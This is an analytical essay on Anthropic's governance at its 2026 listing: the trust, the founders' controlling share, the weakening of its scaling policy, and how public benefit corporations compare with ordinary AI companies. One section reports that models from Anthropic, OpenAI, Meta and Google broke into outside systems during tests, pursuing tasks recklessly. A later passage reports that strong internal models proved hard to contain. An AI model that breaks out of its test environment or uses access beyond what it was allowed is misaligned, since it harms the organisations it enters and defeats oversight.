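If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says that founders can lose their place in the Founder LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, or if the company removes them for "cause". The share goes away after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms,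 according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, which would slow an investor trying to take over the board.

With a majority of the stockholder vote, the founders could also approve an amendment dropping Anthropic's mission by themselves, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. But the board has to propose the amendment first, so the directors the trust elects could resist it at that stage.

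### Does the trust control three seats or four?

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, attributes four of them to the trust, as does the Reuters report in Ya Libnan. Ortutay counts three that the trust elects directly.

The trust is assigned four of the board's seven seats but fully controls only three. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. But as Ortutay explains from the filing, the trust nominates one of those four directors and cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

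Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder can choose most of the board. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. That power therefore allows Amodei to sit on a committee that can obstruct the trust's use of it.

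The founders may not have had this veto before the listing. When loops describes the certificate in force on 7 October, it lists four directors elected by the trust but does not mention any requirement for a committee's consent.

### Who would win a dispute over a delay?

Suppose the trust, the founders and outside investors disagree about whether to delay a model's release. The executives would normally decide first, and the chief executive is a founder. The trust can't give the executives orders, and stockholders don't ordinarily vote on releases. Overruling the executives would require a majority of the board.

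The law requires directors to use their own judgement. If they instead side with whoever chose them, the seventh director has the deciding vote, because the founders' votes decide three seats and the trust fills three.

| The trust wants | The founders want | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Release | Release, unless the seventh director votes to delay |
| Release | Delay | Delay, unless the seventh director votes to release |
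| Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Release | Release | Release |

The table leaves out the other investors because their view would not change the results. They could sell their shares, complain in public or sue, though the safe harbour would probably defeat a lawsuit. They would gain influence if the founders fell out with each other, because the Class F votes would then follow the Class A votes, but they could still decide only the three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

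The first row matters most for safety. Once in place, the seventh director has some independence, because the trust can't dismiss that person without the committee's consent and the committee apparently can't start a dismissal. The founders have more influence before the appointment, because they can reject the trust's nominees until it offers one they like, or leave the seat empty. An empty seat would leave three directors on each side, so a motion to stop the release would fail.

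Something similar has already happened, though nobody has suggested that the founders arranged it. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled his seat by 7 October. For more than four months, the trust was supposed to elect a majority of the board but had chosen only three of its six directors. The other three were the two Amodeis and a director elected by investors. According to loops, the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

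If the seventh director sided with the trust, the founders could try to change the trust through the failsafe. That would take time and probably require the employees' votes. A listed company would also struggle to keep the dispute private, and the delay might be over before the dispute ended.

The founders would lose little of their wealth by waiting. If the delay took $4 billion off the company's value, each founder's stock would fall by about $53 million. If the founders keep their pledges, each would bear only about $11 million of that loss, and charities would bear the rest. Each founder would still have $4 billion of stock after the donations. I think the wish to stay ahead of competitors would be a stronger temptation not to wait, and giving away shares does nothing to reduce it.

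### What Anthropic tells investors about profit

A company selling shares to the public in the United States has to tell buyers about the main risks. Anthropic warned that its governance might produce decisions at odds with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", as Ya Libnan quotes it, and that these decisions could reduce the value of Class A stock. Including "long-term" is unusual, because an ordinary board defends an unprofitable decision by claiming that it will pay off eventually. Anthropic has told investors that some of its decisions may never pay off.

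This warning allows the board to give up profit but does not commit it to doing so. Companies also describe risks broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors who lose money. As an example of restraint, Anthropic says it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. A company short of computing power might have made the same choice for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

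Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers may influence its decisions more than any stockholder does. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November gave third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The filing also disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments to pay for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic has to grow quickly whoever elects its board.

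Anthropic can still afford a single delay. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private sale alongside it, enough to cover the $4 billion loss 29 times. A pause of a year or two would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic would still have to pay many of its bills while losing customers to rivals.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also become investors. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Google bought about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from it. Business partners like Google mostly hold non-voting stock, but a company that supplies the computers and lends the money to pay for them can still influence Anthropic without a vote.

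### Will Anthropic slow down alone?

Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will accept other measures to pace the development of advanced AI only if the whole industry adopts them. He also reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A board that believes this will find it very hard to stop developing advanced AI unless its rivals stop too.

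Anthropic promised more in 2023 than it does now. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published that year, set out the safeguards it needed before training or releasing more dangerous models. If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, the company would have to stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, recounts that employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

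The original policy was looser than that. The essay points out that the pause was only "implicit", meaning it followed from the other rules, and that Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers would not match them. In October 2024 a second version replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, which grades AI developers on risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

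The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training even if rivals continued. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures it recommended for the whole industry. The company would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised more openness, including regular reports on the risks of its models and a published list of nonbinding safety goals.

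Suppose the model in the example needs safeguards that Anthropic doesn't yet have. Under the first policy, the company would have to wait, regardless of the $4 billion. Since February 2026, it can first consider whether a competitor is about to release something similar. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

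The board could change the policy without a stockholder vote. The earlier versions required it to consult the trust first, but not to get the trust's consent. The balancing duty didn't prevent the change either, because directors can sincerely believe that humanity is better off with Anthropic at the front of the field. The original policy had set out in advance at least one kind of case in which safety came before profit. The directors and executives now have more discretion to decide such cases as they arise.

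### Is the trust too weak?

Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine the everyday decisions of directors or managers. Trustees who disagree with the directors have to go through the effort of removing them, he said, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust would have to do so through its directors.

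Anthropic says it created the trust for extreme events, not to intervene in ordinary business. It expected the trust to make sure, for example, that managers check future models carefully for catastrophic risks and don't put being first to market above everything else. It also argues that directors behave differently when they know who can remove them, so the trust may have an effect without dismissing anyone. This answer is reasonable for three of the directors, but the trust needs the founders' committee to agree on the seventh, whose vote would decide a close dispute over a dangerous model.

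Anthropic tells investors that the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees in October 2026 fit his description, with careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, an original trustee, was an AI safety researcher. Trustees without that background can hire advisers, and people with established careers elsewhere may find it easier to stand up to an AI company. But they will depend more on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

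Anthropic has good reasons to want a failsafe in an untested arrangement, but those reasons don't require it to keep the terms private. loops argues that Anthropic should publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement because the public has an interest in who governs increasingly capable AI. Without the agreements, outsiders can't check how many votes it takes to end the trust or whether the trust may appoint whomever it likes.

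The trust could become stronger with time. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If so, the trust would be most powerful after the founders had made many of the decisions it was meant to check.

### Do outside investors have too little say?

Investors can object that they supplied the money and got almost no control. They have also lost the board seat that Anthropic created in 2023 for a director elected by its newer investors, to give their views direct representation "into the future". Yasmin Razavi held that seat in October 2026. After the listing, the Class A and Class F stockholders elect all three directors outside the trust's four seats, so the founders, with their 50.1%, decide who they are. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on this structure.

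Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The difference doesn't prove that weak stockholders are good for a business, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control.

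Anthropic defends the arrangement by describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Reuters report in Ya Libnan adds that the structure spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's concentrates it in Elon Musk. Investors could also read the terms before buying the stock, which closed above its offer price on its second day of trading, at $88.91.

The public also has reason to worry about this, because stockholders sometimes ask a company to be more careful. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist stockholders who tried to raise the matter at annual meetings. At Anthropic a similar proposal would fail if the founders voted against it, even if every other stockholder voted in favour.

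Anthropic argued in 2023 that some directors should answer to people with no money at stake. That argument supports the trust, but it doesn't support giving a majority of the general vote to seven founders who each own about $20 billion of stock, even if they give most of it away. The Class F share protects the founders both from investors who want a model released sooner and from those who want it delayed, so the trust is the only stockholder with a realistic chance of making them delay a release.

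## Do AI companies with a mission duty act differently from those without one?

The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, both public benefit corporations (PBCs), have a legal duty to weigh a mission. Two of their main rivals, Google and Meta, are ordinary corporations with no such duty. If the duty constrains directors, the two PBCs should behave differently from Google and Meta when safety costs money. So far, all four companies have mostly made similar choices. The clearest exception came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon even though it is also a PBC.

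### What would count as evidence

Companies do many responsible things that also pay. A decision is good evidence that the duty constrained a company only if three things are true:

- The company expected the decision to cost it money, even after counting any gain to its reputation.
- A record from the time, or testimony under oath, gives the mission as the reason.
- There are grounds to think an ordinary corporation in the same position would have chosen otherwise.

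Anthropic may have lost nothing by not building image generators, because the decision freed scarce computing power. OpenAI has a better record, since Zico Kolter testified that its safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed. But the published accounts don't include the cost of the delays, and companies without a mission duty also hold back models that need more testing.

Even if a decision met all three conditions, the duty might only have protected directors who already wanted to be careful. Board papers would be better evidence if they showed that most directors wanted the money but turned it down because their lawyers told them they had to. Lawyers could rarely give that advice under Delaware's balancing duty, which sets no minimum weight for the mission. They could more easily give it at OpenAI, whose directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues.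 Not For Private Gain considers this requirement the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained.

Public evidence probably also omits some cases of restraint, because a company that abandons a dangerous project has little reason to announce it, whatever its legal form.

### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the most direct study of the question, Lévesque compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. The AI Now Institute published the study on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Because OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit business and a PBC, Lévesque can also compare how it acted under each structure.

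Lévesque finds that all three companies started from the idea that AI matters too much to society to be left to commercial incentives. By Lévesque's account, they now "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and choose money over mission whenever the two conflict.

The explanation is that building AI costs so much that companies keep needing new money, and they can't keep displeasing the investors who supply it. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, including $13 billion in a single round. In the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. OpenAI lost about $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024.

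This explanation complicates the comparison with Google, whose parent makes large profits from advertising and can pay for much of its AI work itself. Google should therefore find it easier than OpenAI or Anthropic to give up revenue for safety. If the PBCs behave about as well as Google despite more financial pressure, their structures may be having some good effect that does not show up in a simple comparison.

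Lévesque's claim about "any tensions" is also so strong that one costly decision in favour of the mission would disprove it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be such a case. The claim is easier to defend as a description of what usually happens.

In *Coming Soon*, a summary released two weeks before the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first. Lévesque also expects listings to give outsiders two means of enforcement: shareholder activism and securities law, which makes a listed company answerable for what it tells investors.

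Suppose an AI company told investors that it never released a model before outside testing was finished, and then released one early. Investors who lost money as a result could sue the company for misleading them, and the federal securities regulator could also act. The court would ask whether the statement was true, not how the directors had balanced three interests, so Delaware's safe harbour for balancing decisions would not help. But a promise to benefit humanity is hard to prove false, and a company can protect itself by promising less.

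Activist stockholders could put safety proposals to a vote, though the founders can defeat them at Anthropic. Such proposals work just as well at Alphabet or Meta, which are not PBCs. They can make a company more honest about its mission, but they don't strengthen a PBC's duty.

### Safety grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

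| Company | Legal form | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | PBC | C | 2.28 | C | D |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company (China) | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an ordinary company (China) | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
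| xAI | Gave up benefit status in 2024 | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company (China) | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary company (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers companies' plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

The two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, came first and second, averaging 2.47 points to 1.67 for Google DeepMind and Meta. But OpenAI's score was closer to Google DeepMind's (0.27 points apart) than to Anthropic's (0.38), and it received the same letter grade as Google DeepMind in four of the six areas. Much of the gap between the two pairs comes from Anthropic's high score and Meta's low one.

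Four companies are also too few to rule out chance. If legal form had nothing to do with safety, the two PBCs would still take the top two of four places one time in six. Counting all nine companies lowers that chance to one in 36, but then the comparison is mostly with Chinese and European companies, which differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in much more than legal form.

The index also gives companies some credit for their structure. "Company Structure & Mandate" is one of the four indicators under governance and accountability, so a company with a mission in its charter may score better in that area regardless of how it acts. This can't explain Anthropic's lead in other areas, such as information sharing, where it got a B+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-.

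Changes in grades and rankings over time don't show an advantage for PBCs either. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, and its grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 index to C in summer 2026. Meta's rose from D to D+ over the same period. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, two years after it stopped being a benefit corporation.

The most useful evidence in the index is about a promise by the four leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. All four have weakened or cancelled it, and some now say their decision depends on what competitors do. The promise was close to the stated purpose of the two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, and keeping it could have been very expensive. If the duty to balance had much force, these two should have acted differently from Google and Meta in this case.

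In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. None of the three offered to stop first, and according to the Future of Life Institute, each one's support depends on many companies in several countries stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

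In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had supported the US military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It prohibited two military uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

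In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded full access from Anthropic and set a Friday deadline. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reports that he threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

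Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and promised to challenge the designation in court. In a later statement, Amodei accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and said Anthropic objected only to the two uses.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late that Friday night. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, the agreement included the two conditions that the government had just punished Anthropic for. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* describes a third condition, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI argued that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It asked the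 Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The companies differed over how to enforce these limits. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the military use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety protocols. One reason OpenAI gave for the agreement was that AI will create new risks and the people defending the country should have the best tools. It planned to enforce its limits partly by keeping the models in the cloud and running its own safety systems with them to check that the military complied. If the law allowed a form of surveillance that both companies opposed, Anthropic's exception would still forbid it, while OpenAI would have to rely on its other safeguards.

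Anthropic lost its contract by refusing, but the contract was small for a company of its size. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.2 billion, or about $90 million a day, so the full $200 million was little more than two days' revenue. Hegseth implied that the designation would also force any company doing business with the military to stop dealing with Anthropic, though Anthropic disputed that he had the legal power to require this. Many large American companies do some business with the military, so Anthropic risked losing far more than $200 million when it refused.

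Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the terms. His statement fits Anthropic's mission, but it is not evidence of what the directors thought their legal duty required. Board minutes from that week would be more useful.

OpenAI's directors have the same duty to balance as Anthropic's, and a stricter one on safety issues, yet OpenAI signed, so the duty alone can't explain why Anthropic refused. An ordinary corporation can also turn down military work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025.

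Corporate governance scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think the structures of Anthropic and OpenAI help explain why the two companies acted differently. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that Anthropic exists mainly to develop safe AI, under a trust that takes no profit. OpenAI's business now also earns money for a foundation, which has initially committed $25 billion to health, disease research and protection against AI risks. OpenAI can therefore defend a controversial contract by pointing to the good its foundation will do with the income, while Anthropic has to defend such a contract as a step towards safe AI.

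Eldar and Ørberg's argument is plausible, but the sums in this case were small. If OpenAI's deal was worth $200 million and all of it was profit paid out to its owners, the foundation's 26% share would be $52 million, compared with a stake worth about $130 billion at the conversion. Good relations with the government before a stock market listing were probably worth more to OpenAI than the contract, but an ordinary corporation would value those too. Eldar and Ørberg also don't show that Anthropic's trust took any part in the decision.

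The refusal is still the best counterexample to Lévesque's claim, because Anthropic took a serious financial risk for a principle it had stated beforehand. But that principle was narrower than a general objection to war. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. When journalists pressed Amodei about the company's possible role, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

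### When models broke into outside systems

In the summer of 2026 all four companies had to explain how their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents allow a closer comparison than the Pentagon dispute does, because companies of both legal forms faced a similar problem within a few weeks of each other.

| Company | Legal form | What happened | When it became public |
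|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC | Models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |
| Anthropic | PBC | Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | A model entered another company's systems | By August |
| Google | Ordinary corporation | Gemini entered three companies' systems | By September |

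CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports the Meta incident, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports the Google one. Both companies confirmed the break-ins.

Anthropic was frank about its models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It faulted the models as well as the error, because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which did not include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

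OpenAI published technical reports and arranged for outside organisations to assess its models, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it reported to California's attorney general.

The number of break-ins a company admits to is a poor measure of its safety. Suppose two companies each have ten break-ins. One searches its records, finds four and publishes all four, while the other doesn't search and confirms only one that a victim noticed. The first company looks four times as dangerous, although it has better oversight.

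OpenAI was the first of the four to disclose an incident, and Anthropic disclosed the most. This is some evidence that the PBCs are more open, but both companies had other possible reasons to disclose. Hugging Face could have published its own account if OpenAI had stayed silent. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when any AI company would have expected questions about its own tests. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful AI developer, so it would have lost more than Meta if somebody else had exposed its incidents.

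Disclosure carried a risk. California sued OpenAI in November, and a company that saw this might reasonably decide to publish less next time. But no public record shows that directors at either PBC discussed the mission when deciding what to disclose.

### Would either company withhold its strongest models?

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). According to the article, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

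OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. Both answers leave the companies free to release the models later.

This is close to the example of the delayed model, but whether withholding a model would supply the missing proof depends on what the company did with it in the meantime. If the company stopped using the model altogether, it would give up income from customers and the model's help with research. If it kept the model for its own researchers, it could build better products sooner and might gain more than it lost. Withholding the model from the public would then be weak evidence of sacrifice, and much of the danger would remain, as Anthropic implies in its own reply.

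The report covers two public benefit corporations (PBCs) but no ordinary corporations. The PBCs' employees may be more worried than Google's or Meta's because they care more about safety, because their companies' models are more dangerous, or because they find it easier to talk to journalists.

### Founders, staff, customers and regulation

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with more emphasis on safety, chose the PBC form for it, and still run it. Their views could explain both why the company is a PBC and why it refused the Pentagon's terms. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission, given that the founders keep 50.1% of the general vote. Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so founder control alone doesn't set Anthropic apart, and the founders' aims matter more. Outsiders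 will learn more about the structure once someone else runs Anthropic.

Leading AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so a company has to take their opinions seriously. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the board still had a duty to put the mission first in every decision. A revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

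*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening their shareholders, and suggests that the people and businesses around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than traditional shareholders do. OpenAI's employees helped defeat a board that was supposed to protect the mission, while Google's employees pushed their company to give up military work in 2018. Pressure from staff can therefore support a mission or undermine it, and a PBC's charter doesn't control that pressure. Staff pressure may be weaker at Meta, where the Future of Life Institute found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways.

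A reputation for safety can attract business, particularly from companies that want to give AI access to confidential records. After refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic listed its shares at a value of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so investors saw no lasting damage from the refusal. This makes it harder to claim that Anthropic gave up profit in the long run, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was profitable, because demand for AI was growing quickly anyway. An ordinary board that foresaw the same result could have made the same choice.

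Regulation has already led companies with different legal forms to act similarly. As compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the index. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, days after its public release, citing national security. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. The government imposed these limits regardless of the directors' views on the mission.

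*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the recent public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on AI regulation, and finds varied proposals without clear rules. California made more definite proposals in November, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. If rules like these became law, they would bind Google and Meta as much as the two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI. They could make all four companies safer, but would also make it harder to tell whether a duty to consider the mission had changed how the PBCs act.

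## Would a duty to put the mission first work better?

Delaware's duty to balance lets directors choose profit over the mission. A duty to put the mission first would take that choice away, but someone would still have to judge what the mission requires, and they could be wrong or give in to pressure. A company could leave the judgement to its directors, to a foundation or trust, or to a court.

| Design | Who judges what the mission requires | Who can remove them | Why investors might accept it |
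|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause that ranks the mission above profit | The directors | Stockholders, at most companies | They can elect other directors or vote to delete the clause |
| Control by a foundation or trust | Its directors or trustees | Usually only their own colleagues | The foundation also needs profits, or investors can end the arrangement |
| Right for outsiders to sue | A judge | Neither side in the lawsuit | The charter limits who can sue and what they can win |

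### A clause that ranks the mission first

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter already requires directors to consider only the mission. A Delaware PBC might not be able to extend such a clause to every decision, because section 365(a) requires its directors to balance the mission with stockholders' interests. A limited liability company has more freedom to do so, and OpenAI's business was one until 2025.

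The clause's effect depends on who elects the directors. Stockholders who want faster growth can choose directors who sincerely believe that fast growth is best for humanity, and the clause would then change very little.

Investors have accepted a mission-first duty before. OpenAI warned investors in its old for-profit business that the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft still committed up to $13 billion. Investors later objected to the cap on their profits. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing it. So investors may mind a mission-first duty less than a cap on their profits, perhaps because they expect the duty to cost them little.

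### Control by a foundation or trust

A foundation or trust can appoint directors who don't depend on investors' votes. Its members usually choose their own successors, so outsiders can't easily remove a member who judges badly. If the foundation or trust is a charity, a state attorney general can intervene. But Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard whom Fried and Reiter cite, has argued that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly.

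Investors accept this kind of control most readily when the foundation wants profits too. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate company, and uses its income from the company to support a school. A foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and pays for medical research. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, cites research finding that foundation-owned companies do relatively well financially. But as Fried and Reiter point out, these foundations need the company's money for their own missions. Hershey and Novo Nordisk therefore don't show how investors would react to a foundation that regularly asked the business to give up profit.

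The terms that reassure investors can also weaken the foundation. A foundation with a large stake loses money whenever it delays a product. If investors can end the arrangement, as a large enough supermajority can at Anthropic, the people in charge may hesitate to use their power.

### A right for outsiders to sue

Judges have no shares in the company and don't need its directors' approval to stay in office. But they know little about AI, and would struggle to decide whether a model's medical benefits justify a small chance of disaster. They could more easily enforce a specific promise, such as not releasing a model before outside testing is finished.

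Investors would worry that rivals and campaigners would use such a right to harass the company. The model legislation limits that risk by letting a company choose which outsiders may sue and by ruling out damages.

Who has the right to sue matters a great deal. Anthropic's advisers have explained that the company and some of its long-term stockholders can sue the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would presumably not sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy. A safety organisation with the right to sue would have the opposite incentive.

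### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI had a duty to put its mission first, and a nonprofit controlled it. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so no investor could vote them out.

On 17 November, four of the six directors told the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a video call that they were dismissing him. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The sixth director, Greg Brockman, was not on the call and resigned from the company in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the business, had only a few minutes' notice.

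People still dispute why the board fired Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. Press reports described fears that he was commercialising AI too quickly, and a quarrel over a paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The board had also learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. A former director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked him.

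Investors and managers demanded that the board take Altman back. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the duty for a charity that exists to make AI safe, but it gave the staff no reason to stay.

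Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. The board soon gave in, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Altman returned to the board the following March.

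A stricter duty would not have helped OpenAI's directors, who already had about the strictest one a company can have. They lost because the company could not run without its researchers or Microsoft's computers. They might have done better if they had published their evidence, prepared the staff and warned Microsoft, so some of the failure may be due to how they handled the dismissal.

The crisis is also weaker evidence about ordinary safety decisions. Most employees wouldn't resign over a two-week delay to a model, and OpenAI has accepted delays that its safety committee requested. A foundation may be able to win small disputes even if it would lose one over who runs the company.

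### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The second test is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give the brand an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could ask for one of them to be removed. They had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

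For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected because the closure would hurt the local economy, and by their account Unilever gave way.

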